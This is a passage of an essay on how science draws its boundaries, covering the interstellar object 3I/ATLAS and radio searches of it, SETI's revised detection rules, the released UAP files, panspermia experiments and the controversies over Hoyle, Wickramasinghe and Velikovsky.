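On 1 July 2025 a telescope of the ATLAS asteroid-warning system discovered the third known interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS. Loeb and two co-authors soon discussed whether it might be technology in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (2025), but wrote that it was by far most likely a natural object, probably a comet. In public Loeb raised the possibility that it was a mothership that might release probes. People who heard only that suggestion would not have known how unlikely he thought it was.

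Loeb's case rested partly on the size of 3I/ATLAS. *The Loeb Scale* (2025), which proposes a ranking of interstellar objects by how anomalous they are, put its diameter at about 20 kilometres. Small interstellar objects should vastly outnumber large ones, so astronomers should have found a million smaller ones first. An object that big would also imply about 10,000 times more rocky material between the stars than theory allows. The paper also noted that nobody had detected cometary gas. It ranked 3I/ATLAS at Level 4 and the second interstellar object, the ordinary-looking comet 2I/Borisov, at Level 0.

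Later observations removed much of this. Astronomers established that 3I/ATLAS was behaving as a comet, and the Associated Press gives its size as between 440 metres and 5.6 kilometres. Mass scales with the cube of width, so at the same density the upper figure cuts the excess from 10,000 times to about 200, and the lower one eliminates it. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) explains that Level 4 means the object deserves a documented plan for further tests, and is not a probability of artificial origin. Such a plan is sensible, but people were always likely to read the number as a probability because the scale is named after the best-known advocate of alien visitors.

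The SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, had meanwhile checked the most testable version of the idea. Its astronomers pointed the Allen Telescope Array, a group of 42 radio dishes, at the comet for more than seven hours in July 2025. They looked for narrowband signals, which occupy a very small range of frequencies. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026), about a later search with the same telescope, explains that human transmitters often produce such signals, while natural radio sources spread their energy over a wider range. A distant transmitter's frequency should also drift as it and the telescope move relative to each other, and the signal should come from one place in the sky.

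The search picked up nearly 74 million narrowband signals. The team discarded those that looked like human interference or did not fit the comet's motion, which left slightly more than 200, and traced all of them to technology on the Earth's surface or to satellites. Other groups also searched, including Breakthrough Listen, a SETI programme, which observed the comet on 18 December, the day before its closest approach to Earth. It used the large telescope at Green Bank, where Drake had begun searching in 1960. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, reported no candidate signal down to 100 milliwatts, roughly what a home Wi-Fi router puts out.

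These results refute the claim that 3I/ATLAS was broadcasting narrowband radio at those frequencies during the observations. They do not rule out a spacecraft that was switched off or transmitted in some other way. The searchers also did not need Loeb's argument to justify the effort. Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, pointed out that NASA's two Voyager probes will one day drift through other planetary systems, so artificial interstellar objects certainly exist. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026), which describes observations with China's giant radio dish, concedes that the evidence favours a comet but argues that such a rare and brief visitor is worth a search anyway.

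The Robertson Panel had thought it a waste to investigate every report, which was reasonable when there were thousands of saucer reports. Astronomers have found only three interstellar objects in eight years, so spending a few hours of telescope time on them is a small commitment. The observations also let SETI astronomers answer the public's question with a measurement, and nobody could accuse them of refusing to look.

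### Rules for announcing aliens

In June 2026 the International Academy of Astronautics published a new version of the rules its SETI committee has kept since 1989 for announcing a discovery. Under the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), someone who thinks they have found a signal should try to confirm it, ideally with help from more than one organisation using different instruments. If the investigators agree that it is real, they should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They should publish a peer-reviewed report with the data, and keep copies in at least two places. Nobody should reply before international consultations.

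SETI's revised rules let scientists discuss a candidate while they are still checking it, if only to stop rumours, provided that they label speculation as speculation. Scientists should also say promptly if a reported candidate turns out not to be alien. New Atlas' *It became too easy to shout ‘aliens’, so SETI changed its rules* reported that the rules allow no public announcement before independent confirmation, which is stricter than the text itself.

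The declaration does its boundary work through procedure. It names no offender and bans no hypothesis, whereas Condon wanted to horsewhip people who taught pseudoscience. It describes how SETI scientists behave, and anyone who goes to the newspapers first has placed himself outside that group. The committee's chair, the astrophysicist Michael Garrett, said that SETI scientists do not "shout 'alien'" at every strange blip. Steve Desch, an astrophysicist at Arizona State University and one of Loeb's most persistent critics, told New Atlas that he didn't know whether the rules were a response to Loeb but could see them being one. Loeb was probably at most part of the reason, since the committee began the revision in 2022, three years before anyone had seen 3I/ATLAS.

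A footnote also excludes UAP in the Earth's atmosphere from the declaration, which covers radio signals, lasers, waste heat from huge structures and even an artefact. The press release marks the same distinction by putting "Astronomy-based" before SETI. The declaration would therefore cover an alien probe passing Mars but not the same probe over Nevada. This is philosophically odd, because the evidence for the probe over Nevada might be better. In practice, the exclusion keeps SETI's committee away from a large body of reports that its methods were not made for, and from the people who collect them.

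The rules are voluntary, and institutions do not sign them. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers and practitioners had been involved, but Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they sent a draft to more than 350 people and got 30 responses on its content. Most of those who responded liked the draft, and a large majority of the committee members who voted later approved the final text. It is still hard to say how many SETI researchers feel bound by the rules.

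### Files and a council

While SETI astronomers were tightening their rules, the Trump administration began publishing UAP files on a Pentagon website. The first release, on 8 May 2026, contained 158 documents, photographs and videos. By the seventh release, in October, there were 478 files, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026) reported another batch on 20 November.

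People who study UFOs for a living found the first release thin, according to reactions collected in *The UFO files*, a Space.com article. Mark Rodeghier, who directs a centre named after Hynek, said that many of the government files were already available, though it helped to have them in one place with fewer redactions. Alejandro Rojas of Enigma Labs, a company that gathers sightings, complained that most cases lacked coordinates, altitude, confirmed speed and details of the sensor. He suspected that many were included because there was too little data to identify the object, not because it had behaved strangely. Gold was more impressed and praised the government for admitting that it didn't know.

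Rojas's suspicion affects how one reads the whole collection. The Pentagon describes the cases as unresolved, so the files leave out identified balloons and birds, and a reader cannot tell from them how often investigation succeeds. Loeb has cited a figure, which he attributed to AARO, that neither American technology nor known foreign systems could explain 40 per cent of observed phenomena. That share could include birds, some of which may never be identified because the images are blurred.

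The seventh release includes a report by two federal agents of a silent black triangle above a ridge near a sensitive site in the western United States in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Put Better Sensors At The Locations'* (2026) compared AARO's account of the sighting with the FBI's. In AARO's account, the object rose for about ten seconds, hovered for twenty and vanished in another two or three. In the FBI's, the whole sighting lasted about three seconds. The investigators published no raw sensor recordings, and the accompanying pictures are illustrations. Nobody can work out the object's speed from this evidence, though the agents may well have seen something remarkable.

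In June 2026 the administration also made Loeb chair of a new UAP Science Advisory Council, which has more than a dozen members. They include Tim Gallaudet, a retired rear admiral who says that the United States has recovered crashed alien craft, and Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine. Kovac (2026), in *The White House goes all in on aliens*, writes that the council has no budget beyond some travel expenses and no access to classified material. It reports to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and to a board whose members' names are secret. Loeb wants to publish the council's findings in peer-reviewed journals, and says he starts by assuming that UAP are the work of humans.

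Loeb's critics were not reassured. Desch told CBS News that Loeb uses flawed methods to reach wild conclusions and shuns the established science that looks for life elsewhere. Sean Kirkpatrick, a physicist who used to investigate UAP at AARO, thought the choice of members showed more interest in fringe theories than in hard science. Other astronomers resent Loeb's habit of taking claims to the public before peer review. These complaints concern his conduct and associates, not his credentials, which are beyond reproach. They also show how much SETI's standing has improved since Senator Proxmire ridiculed it.

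Loeb answers that his critics lack imagination and that better data would settle the matter. He is surely right about the data. By November 2026, after months as chair, he was saying much the same as NASA's panel had three years earlier. IBTimes UK's *White House UAP Advisor Says Military Secrecy Exists* quotes him as having seen no "conclusive evidence for alien technologies", only insufficient data on orbs and triangles. He also doubted that anyone could hide a recovered spacecraft from a president so interested in the subject, though he added, in IBTimes UK's *Why Harvard Physicist Avi Loeb Doubts Claims*, that such evidence "may exist". The White House had given UFO research a standing it had lacked since 1969, but this had not improved the evidence.

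### How much stigma is left

Scientists may still not feel free to study UAP. *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously* (Kluger, 2026) describes a June 2026 forum in a Senate office building where speakers acknowledged that they were risking their reputations. Jennice Vilhauer, a psychologist on Loeb's council, says that only about 5 per cent of people in the military report what they see, because they fear stigma. Establishing such a figure would require an anonymous survey of people who had kept quiet.

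*UFOs in the Academy* is an interview study of tenure-track professors and scientists at private research organisations who have openly worked on UAP. It distinguishes explicit boundary work, in which academics say that the subject is not legitimate, from implicit boundary work, which operates through professional training, the media and the government. Young researchers can learn to avoid a subject without anyone forbidding it. This fits the history since the Robertson Panel fairly well, though the study also found that the effects were changing during the interview period. The study covers only people who worked on UAP despite the stigma, and judging how strong the stigma is would require evidence from the scientists it deterred.

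For *Faculty perceptions of unidentified aerial phenomena* (2023), Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell surveyed tenured and tenure-track academics in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities and got 1,460 usable responses. Respondents in every discipline were more often curious than sceptical or indifferent, and most thought academic research on UAP was important. Nearly a fifth said that they or someone close to them had seen UAP.

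Only about 4 per cent of the people contacted for this survey replied, and academics who care about UFOs are more likely to open an email about them. Sturrock's survey of astronomers in the 1970s showed substantial support even if everyone who didn't reply was counted as hostile. The same assumption here would leave support at no more than 4 per cent. The real figure is presumably much higher, but this survey cannot show how much higher, and Sturrock's old numbers are still the better guide to what a whole profession thought.

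## Panspermia inside and outside astrobiology

Panspermia is the hypothesis that life travels between worlds, so life on Earth may have begun somewhere else. Nobody has observed a living thing doing so. The respectable and disreputable versions of panspermia are harder to separate than SETI and the study of flying saucers, because they share a name, a history and some of the same evidence. Astrobiologists do experiments on whether bacteria could travel between planets inside rocks, but few of them take seriously the claims that comets bring influenza or that octopuses came from space.

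### Seeds, spores and a spaceship

In the mid-nineteenth century Louis Pasteur and John Tyndall showed that life does not arise spontaneously from lifeless matter today. Darwin and others concluded that life must have begun on Earth long ago, under better conditions. Some scientists suspected instead that it had never begun here. The physicist Lord Kelvin suggested in 1871 that a meteorite had carried the first organisms to Earth. In 1903 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed that the pressure of starlight, the force Loeb later invoked for 'Oumuamua, pushes spores from one planetary system to another.

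In *Directed Panspermia* (1973), Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and the chemist Leslie Orgel discussed the theories that life reached Earth as spores travelling through space or inside a meteorite. They thought neither theory absurd, but both faced serious objections. Carl Sagan had calculated that radiation would almost certainly kill any known spore on the way, and he thought it unlikely that even one meteorite from another planetary system had ever reached the Earth's surface. Crick and Orgel therefore considered a third possibility, that a civilisation elsewhere had deliberately sent microbes here in an unmanned spaceship.

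They first argued that there had been enough time for a technological society to develop elsewhere before the solar system formed. Planets like the Earth may have existed 6.5 billion years earlier, and life here needed only about four billion years to produce such a society. They then appealed to what they called cosmic reversibility: if humans will soon be able to infect a lifeless planet, another society could have infected ours. A ship travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy within 100 million years, and frozen bacteria would survive the trip better than mice or humans. They suggested "missionary zeal" as a possible motive.

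Crick and Orgel offered as evidence two facts that they called weak. Living things depend on molybdenum, which is rare on Earth, and all organisms then known used the same genetic code, as one would expect if they descended from a single shipment. They concluded that the evidence was too poor to judge how probable their theory was.

*Icarus*, a journal of solar system research, could publish the paper because it claimed very little and divided an extravagant idea into questions that other people could study, such as how long bacteria survive near absolute zero and which of them would grow in the chemical soup of the early Earth. Crick and Orgel also acknowledged that science-fiction writers had often used the idea, then proposed a much more specific version. It must have helped that Crick was famous and that Sagan, who edited *Icarus* at the time, had discussed the argument with them. The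 idea had taken shape at a 1971 meeting in Soviet Armenia on communicating with extraterrestrials, so its first audience was unusually open to ideas about aliens. TIME's *Were We Planted Here?* introduced the theory to the public as a Nobel laureate's latest idea.

The two facts, already weak evidence, soon became weaker. Critics pointed out that molybdenum is more plentiful in seawater than in the Earth's crust, as Christian Orlic explains in Scientific American's *The Origins of Directed Panspermia*. In 1979 biologists found that human mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, use a slightly different genetic code. Orlic suggests that Orgel gave up the theory while Crick kept defending it. According to OpenMind, their joint 1993 article no longer mentioned an extraterrestrial society.

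### Microbes inside rocks

Sagan's objection to meteorites applied to travel between stars, and distances within the solar system are far smaller. *Interplanetary transmissions of life in an evolutionary context* (2020) notes that some scientists still doubted that planets could exchange rocks. That doubt faded in the 1980s, when geochemists found that gas trapped in a meteorite matched the Martian atmosphere. Lithopanspermia, the transfer of organisms inside rocks, then became an ordinary research subject, and researchers could test one step of the journey at a time.

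The first step is ejection, when an asteroid hits Mars and throws rock into space. The shock must not kill whatever lives in the rock. In a 2026 experiment, Lily Zhao, K. T. Ramesh and colleagues put *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium known for withstanding radiation, between two steel plates and hit them with a third. Pressures reached 3 gigapascals, about 30,000 times atmospheric pressure. The Brighter Side of News' *Martian microbes can survive being blasted into space* reports that about 95 per cent of the cells survived at 1.4 gigapascals and less than 10 per cent at 2.9. PNAS Nexus' *Microbe survives the pressures of impact-induced ejection from Mars* reports that 60 per cent survived at 2.4 gigapascals, although some membranes had ruptured. The researchers kept the cells moist and the shock lasted microseconds, so the experiment tested the effect of pressure but not the other effects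 of an impact.

Earlier experimenters had used higher pressures and found far fewer survivors. *Survival of fossils under extreme shocks induced by hypervelocity impacts* puts typical survival rates between one in ten thousand and one in ten million. Even at these rates, between ten and 10,000 of the about 100 million microbes in a gram of soil would still be alive.

The second step is the journey through space. *DNA Damage and Survival Time Course of Deinococcal Cell Pellets* (Kawaguchi, Shibuya and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Japanese Tanpopo experiment exposed dried *Deinococcus* pellets of different thicknesses on the outside of the International Space Station. Panels of samples came back after 384, 769 and 1,126 days. After three years, no cells had survived in a layer one micrometre thick, and few had survived in pellets of *D. radiodurans* 100 micrometres thick. Pellets of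 half a millimetre or more did about as well as samples kept in a laboratory on Earth, because the dead cells on top shielded those underneath from ultraviolet light.

Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated from the three dates that a pellet could last two to eight years in interplanetary space in sunlight, and about 48 years in the dark. These are long extrapolations from three points, and the station orbits inside the Earth's magnetic field, which keeps out much of the cosmic radiation. Travel time is a bigger difficulty, because most rocks that get from Mars to Earth take around ten million years, though a few may arrive within months or years. The experiment shows that bacteria could survive the fastest trips without rock around them, but it is hard to see how they would have left Mars without it.

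The last step is entry into the atmosphere. *Spore-Forming Thermophilic Bacterium within Artificial Meteorite Survives Entry into the Earth's Atmosphere* reports an experiment in which Russian researchers put heat-loving bacteria inside basalt discs 1.4 centimetres thick on the outside of the Foton-M4 satellite. The surface of the basalt melted during re-entry, but the researchers recovered living cells from 4 of 24 wells. Microbes also survived re-entry on the Bion-M No. 2 satellite in 2025. Коршунов (2026) reported this result in *Влияние орбиты*, an article for the newspaper *Izvestia* with a headline announcing that bacteria had confirmed that life could have come from Mars. The result confirmed only that microbes can survive re-entry, and under mild conditions, because a satellite re-enters at less than 8 kilometres per second, whereas a rock from another planet arrives at 11 or more.

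### Multiplying the steps

Surviving each step separately is much easier than surviving all of them. Turyshev (2026), in *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth*, writes the probability that living cells from elsewhere founded life on Earth as a product:

P(hard) = P(life) × K × P(est)

- **P(life)** is the probability that the other world had life.
- **K** is the probability that organisms get from there to here alive.
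- **P(est)** is the probability that they then establish themselves.

K is itself the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it: leaving the planet alive, escaping its planetary system, surviving the transit, hitting the Earth, surviving entry and surviving the landing. If each were one in ten, K would be one in a million.

Nobody knows P(life) or P(est), so Turyshev does not calculate a final probability. Instead, he compares possible sources by how well their rocks would protect organisms inside them. Surviving entry into the atmosphere requires 2 to 5 centimetres of rock. A trip of 100 to 10,000 years requires at most about 10 centimetres, but the much more common trips of 100,000 to 10 million years require between half a metre and a metre, and few lightly shocked rocks are that big. He concludes that early Mars is the only serious alternative to the Earth as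 the birthplace of our life, and that other stars are not competitive sources. An origin on Earth remains the default. In 2006, *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* suggested that life might be older than the Earth, and a referee asked for the same default in the paper's published reviews.

Turyshev calls this hard panspermia and distinguishes it from soft panspermia, in which space supplies only organic molecules and life begins on Earth. There is now excellent evidence for part of the soft version. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back 121.6 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. SciTechDaily's *NASA Uncovers Life’s Building Blocks in Asteroid Bennu’s Pristine Sample* reports that the sample contained 14 of the 20 amino acids that life uses to make proteins, and all five bases that carry genetic information in DNA and RNA. Contamination on Earth, a long-standing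 problem with meteorites, is a much less likely explanation here because the sample came straight from space.

Most of this chemistry seems not to come from living things. Amino acids come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost only the left, but Bennu has roughly equal amounts of both. In a February 2026 study, described in ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Αστεροειδής Bennu* (2026), researchers also counted 19 amino acids with no known role in biology. From the isotopes in glycine, the simplest amino acid, they inferred that it had formed in irradiated ice, whereas glycine in the Murchison meteorite, which fell in Australia in 1969, had apparently formed in liquid water. In November another team compared another amino acid, β-alanine, in the two rocks. *Bennu asteroid analysis suggests unexpected origins for organics in space* (Stefanacci, 2026) reports that the same process may have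 made it in both, but far apart in the early solar system.

The Bennu samples therefore support the view that asteroids delivered useful chemicals to the young Earth. They do not show that these chemicals were necessary for life to begin, and they contain no sign of life. This distinction is easily lost, as when O'Callaghan (2026), in *Scientists are now seriously asking if humans were seeded by aliens*, credits the samples with helping panspermia gain ground, though he says they contain only some of the building blocks of life.

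### Hoyle and Wickramasinghe

Fred Hoyle helped work out how stars make the chemical elements, and also wrote novels. In the 1970s he and his former student Chandra Wickramasinghe argued that the dust between the stars contains a great deal of organic matter. They were right, and Wickramasinghe had said so before most astronomers accepted it. They then argued that much of the dust was bacteria. Their best evidence was infrared light from near the centre of the galaxy, which dust had absorbed in almost the same pattern as dried *E. coli* does in a laboratory. Critics replied that the pattern comes from bonds between carbon and hydrogen, which many lifeless substances also have.

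In *Diseases from Space* (1979), Hoyle and Wickramasinghe proposed that comets shed viruses that fall to Earth and cause epidemics. This would explain why influenza sometimes breaks out in distant places at the same time. They also surveyed British boarding schools after an influenza outbreak and found that one house might have many cases while another had almost none, although the pupils mixed every day. But infections that pass from person to person also spread unevenly, since one infectious child can infect many others who sleep in the same dormitory. Viruses also reproduce by using the machinery of their hosts' cells, so a virus from a comet would have to be already adapted to animals it had never encountered. Influenza viruses have close relatives in birds and pigs, and the strain behind that outbreak nearly matched one from about 1950, which many virologists suspect is because it came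 from a frozen sample.

The physicist Paul Davies told O'Callaghan that the book pushed Hoyle off the edge of the scientific community. In 1985 Hoyle, Wickramasinghe and others accused an unknown forger of faking the feathers on the Natural History Museum's *Archaeopteryx*, the most famous fossil link between reptiles and birds. Hoyle and Wickramasinghe believed that evolution advanced when new genes arrived from space, and a gradual transition conflicted with that idea. They had photographed the fossil and thought the feathered areas had a different texture, as if somebody had pressed modern feathers into a paste of ground limestone. Alan Charig and colleagues at the museum answered in *Science* in 1986. They found no paste, but they did find hairline cracks and tiny mineral growths that ran through the feathered areas and matched on the two facing slabs, which a forger could hardly have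 arranged.

### A journal of their own

After 2009 supporters of these ideas could publish in the online *Journal of Cosmology*, where Wickramasinghe was an editor. In 2011 it published a claim by Richard Hoover, a NASA scientist, that filaments he had found in meteorites were fossil bacteria. Hoover argued that they contained too little nitrogen to be recent contamination. Critics thought they might be mineral growths. NASA said that it could not support a claim that other experts had not properly examined, and noted that Hoover had earlier submitted the paper to the *International Journal of Astrobiology*, where it had not completed peer review.

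Two years later Wickramasinghe and his colleagues reported diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells, in stones collected near Polonnaruwa in Sri Lanka after people saw a fireball. They ruled out contamination because the shells had nearly the same chemical composition as the surrounding stone. The diatom specialist Patrick Kociolek recognised freshwater species from Earth in the pictures and said they did not look fossilised. Other critics said that nobody had shown the stones to be meteorites rather than stones that were already on the ground.

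Bad papers also appear in established journals. In 2018, Edward Steele, Wickramasinghe and 31 others argued in *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology* that viruses from comets helped to cause the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many animal groups more than 500 million years ago. They also suggested that octopuses might have arrived as frozen eggs. They treated the octopus's strange biology, including an unusual ability to edit the RNA copies of its genes, as a sudden break from its ancestors. But the octopus genome, which other researchers had published in 2015, clearly belongs to a mollusc, and squid and cuttlefish edit their RNA in the same way. The virologist Karin Moelling wrote in a commentary for the same journal that nobody could take the main claim seriously.

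Experiments on hardier animals are also discouraging, and suggest that an octopus egg would survive only a very gentle landing. *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts* reports that tardigrades, which can withstand exposure to open space, survived impacts at 0.73 kilometres per second, but that only fragments were recovered at 0.9 kilometres per second.

### Who was excluded, and why

Testability does not explain where astrobiologists drew the line. Crick and Orgel's proposal was about the hardest of all to test, while anyone with access to the fossil could check the claim that somebody had glued feathers to *Archaeopteryx*. That claim was false but met Popper's criterion, and Laudan's objection to that criterion was that it counts such claims as scientific. The respectable version of panspermia is also hard to test. *Feasibility of Detecting Interstellar Panspermia in Astrophysical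 Environments* (2021) calculates how inhabited planets would be distributed if life spread from star to star rather than starting separately on each planet. Using that test would require a good many inhabited planets, and Earth is the only one known.

Reputation was not enough to keep a scientist in the field either. Hoyle was as eminent as Crick, but astrobiologists still excluded him. Nor did they exclude people just for being wrong. In 1996, while NASA was turning exobiology into astrobiology, a team led by NASA scientist David McKay announced possible microfossils in a Martian meteorite, and President Clinton spoke about it at the White House. The announcement rescued the reputation of Davies, whom somebody had denounced at a conference banquet that January for suggesting that life could pass between Mars and Earth. Most scientists now think that the shapes are not biological in origin,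 but McKay's team kept its standing. The team had published in *Science*, presented its case as an interpretation of several clues, and worked on a meteorite that other laboratories could study.

A better explanation is how much people claimed and how they responded to criticism. Crick and Orgel said they could not estimate the probability of their theory, and Orgel eventually dropped it. Hoyle and Wickramasinghe moved from organic dust to bacteria, epidemics and a forged fossil, and good objections to one claim did little to delay the next. By the time of the Polonnaruwa stones, many scientists probably stopped reading when they saw Wickramasinghe's name. That was a sensible way to save time, but it was unfair to individual papers. It also left him with sympathetic editors and fewer of the critics who might have stopped him. He had been right about organic dust when most astronomers doubted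 it, and he may have learned from this to discount their doubts about everything else.

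## Velikovsky, and the later acceptance of asteroid impacts

Fred Hoyle was an eminent astronomer whose ideas about comets damaged his reputation. Immanuel Velikovsky, who also thought a comet had changed the history of life, was a psychoanalyst with no scientific reputation. Born in Russia in 1895, he came to New York in 1939 to write a book about Freud but spent much of the next decade reading ancient texts instead. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), he argued that Venus and Mars had nearly hit the Earth within recorded history. Astronomers were furious. By the 1990s, most scientists accepted that an object from space had struck the Earth at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, and some of Velikovsky's admirers think this shows he was ahead of his time.

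### Venus as a comet

Velikovsky began by wondering whether a natural catastrophe had caused the plagues in Exodus. After some weeks of searching for an Egyptian account of the same events, he found a papyrus in which a man called Ipuwer laments plague and social collapse. He then found stories of fire from the sky, great floods and a motionless sun in texts from Mesopotamia to Mexico, and concluded that they were eyewitness reports of the same events. In his reconstruction, Jupiter threw out a comet that passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC and again about fifty years later, when Joshua saw the sun stand still. He explained manna as carbohydrate from the comet's tail. He thought the comet later pushed Mars into a series of encounters with the Earth, the last of which, in 687 BC, lengthened the year from 360 days to 365¼. In his account, the comet then settled into a stable orbit as the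 planet Venus.

Gravity does not move planets around like this, so Velikovsky claimed that electric and magnetic forces played a large part in the solar system. In a 1946 pamphlet he had claimed that gravitation was itself electromagnetic. Carleton University's *Immanuel Velikovsky* objects that his solar system doesn't conserve energy or momentum. Throwing Venus out of Jupiter would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in nine months. Venus would then have had to lose most of its surplus energy in a few centuries, because its orbit is now the most nearly circular of any planet's.

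Some of his critics used worse arguments. Frank Edmondson, an astronomer at Indiana, wrote that if the Earth had stopped turning, Joshua and his companions would have flown off at 900 miles an hour. Velikovsky's defenders correctly replied that this depends on how quickly it stopped. If it had taken six hours, Joshua would have felt a sideways push of about a five-hundredth of his weight. It is much harder to explain what absorbed the Earth's spin and then restored it.

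### The pressure on Macmillan

Macmillan, which published Velikovsky's book, also published many of the textbooks that American scientists wrote and assigned to their students. Harlow Shapley, the director of the Harvard College Observatory, had met Velikovsky in 1946 and told him that if Velikovsky's theory were true, neither of them would be there to discuss it. In January 1950 *Harper's Magazine* ran a preview of the book, and Shapley wrote to Macmillan twice. He had not seen the manuscript, but he compared the project to the "Black Arts" and said that publication would end his relations with the firm. Juergens quotes the letters at length in *Minds in Chaos*. He was a partisan of Velikovsky, and his judgements of the critics need some discounting, but the letters reflect badly on Shapley even without them.

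Macmillan's president sent the book to three outside readers, and a majority apparently favoured publication. It came out on 3 April and topped the best-seller lists for twenty weeks. By late May professors at several large universities were refusing to see Macmillan's salesmen. Dean McLaughlin, an astronomer at Michigan, wrote to the firm that the book was nothing but lies, and that he had not read it and never would. On 8 June Velikovsky agreed to let Doubleday, which had no textbook department, take over the rights. Macmillan then dismissed James Putnam, the editor who had signed the book, after 25 years with the company. Gordon Atwater, who ran the Hayden Planetarium in New York, had lost his job in March after praising the book and announcing a show based on it.

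Shapley told *Newsweek* that he had made no threats and knew of nobody who had. His denial is hard to reconcile with his January letters, but he may not have led the campaign. Paul Herget, the director of the Cincinnati observatory, wrote that he had participated vigorously and did not regard Shapley as the leader. According to Alice Gregory's review of *The Pseudoscience Wars*, a history of the affair, Macmillan allegedly received more than a thousand letters of protest, including one whose writer placed the book "far below science-fiction".

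Otto Struve, who later protected Frank Drake's search for alien signals, asked Atwater to withdraw his support for Velikovsky. Howard Robertson, who went on to chair the CIA's panel on flying saucers, called Velikovsky's book too ludicrous to deserve a serious rebuttal.

Many of the letter writers objected to a respected scientific publisher carrying the book, and they got the publisher to drop it. But the campaign did nothing to stop people from reading the book, and it gave Velikovsky a legitimate, documented grievance.

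### Why scientists reacted so strongly

In *Separating the Pseudo From Science*, the historian Michael Gordin (2012) explains why scientists, who ignore most bad books, did not ignore Velikovsky's. Phrenology and similar doctrines had started inside science, and scientists expelled them only after a long argument. Velikovsky's theory, by contrast, was "born pseudoscientific", in Gordin's phrase. Velikovsky belonged to none of the disciplines he proposed to overturn, and their members attacked him before his book was published. Gordin connects this reaction to the early Cold War, when American scientists had more money and prestige than ever, but also new anxieties about oversight and integrity.

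They had also recently seen what could go wrong when, in August 1948, the Soviet state endorsed the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Gordin's *How Lysenkoism Became Pseudoscience* (2012) argues that American biologists, in fighting Lysenko, created a template that scientists then applied to other rejected theories, including Velikovsky's. The two cases were not much alike, because Lysenko had a government's support while Velikovsky had a publisher and many readers.

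Gordin's explanation gets some support from Britain, where scientists rejected the book almost as completely but, by Juergens's account, with less emotion. The book's astronomy was equally bad in both countries, so something about the American situation probably explains the stronger reaction there. It could have been the Cold War, or simply that American critics were able to threaten a textbook publisher.

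Velikovsky also drew a boundary around science, attacking creationists who tried to connect Noah's flood with his comet for mixing science with religion. Whitcomb and Morris, in turn, removed traces of his ideas from *The Genesis Flood*, the founding book of modern creationism. Gordin concludes that people on the fringe copy whatever scientists do to mark themselves off, so the fringe grows when science has high prestige. He calls pseudoscience the shadow of science. The Velikovskians fit this description, since they later had journals and societies of their own. But the description can't be used to identify which theories are wrong. Gordin thinks society must still decide what to teach and fund, and for that he relies on the consensus of scientists.

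### A hot planet and a noisy one

Velikovsky correctly predicted that Venus would be hot and that Jupiter would emit radio waves. These predictions give his supporters a better argument than the boycott does.

Astronomers knew that the cloud tops of Venus were cold, at about −25°C, and many expected its surface to be similar to the Earth's. In 1961 radio astronomers estimated the surface temperature at about 315°C, and data from Mariner 2 soon raised the estimate to more than 400°C. Astronomers had discovered radio noise from Jupiter in 1955. In 1962 the astronomer Lloyd Motz and the mathematical physicist Valentine Bargmann wrote to *Science* to credit Velikovsky with predicting both the heat of Venus and the radio noise from Jupiter. They said they disagreed with his theories but thought other scientists should now examine them objectively.

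Velikovsky was right that Venus is hot, but he thought this was because it was young and had not had time to cool. Venus is hot because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere lets in some sunlight and traps the heat that the surface gives off. Rupert Wildt had suggested in 1940 that this greenhouse effect might make the surface hotter than boiling water, so the idea of a hot Venus was not new. Velikovsky was also right to expect radio noise from Jupiter, but he expected it because he thought electric charges governed the solar system. Jupiter's radio bursts come from particles moving in its strong magnetic field, which doesn't steer planets.

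A correct prediction is still some evidence for a theory, and we can estimate roughly how much. Suppose an astronomer in 1950 put the odds against Velikovsky's theory at a million to one, and thought there was a one in ten chance that Venus was very hot for some ordinary reason. If the theory made a hot Venus certain, finding that Venus was hot would cut the odds against the theory by a factor of ten, to a hundred thousand to one. The radio noise would cut them further, but not by much, because Velikovsky did not say how strong it would be or at what frequencies.

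The same reasoning applies to his failures, one of which was serious. In 1946 he had chosen two crucial tests of his theory, whether Venus was hot and whether it was surrounded by petroleum-like gases left over from the comet's tail. He wrote to Wildt and to Walter Adams at Mount Wilson, who both told him that the planet's spectrum showed no sign of such gases. He kept the claim and said in the book that finding or not finding the gases would be a decisive check. In 1963 a member of the Mariner 2 team concluded that the clouds were made of hydrocarbons, which delighted Velikovsky's supporters, but the clouds are in fact mostly sulphuric acid.

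In the sympathetic *Science and Catastrophism, from Velikovsky to the Present Day*, Palmer (2012) concedes that the successes did not prove the theory and argues only that they entitled it to a fair hearing. In 1963, Alfred de Grazia, a political scientist at New York University, had devoted an issue of his journal, *American Behavioral Scientist*, to the affair. He and his contributors presented Velikovsky as an outsider whom insiders had mistreated, and they were largely right. The mistreatment doesn't show that his theory had merit, though readers could easily conclude that it did.

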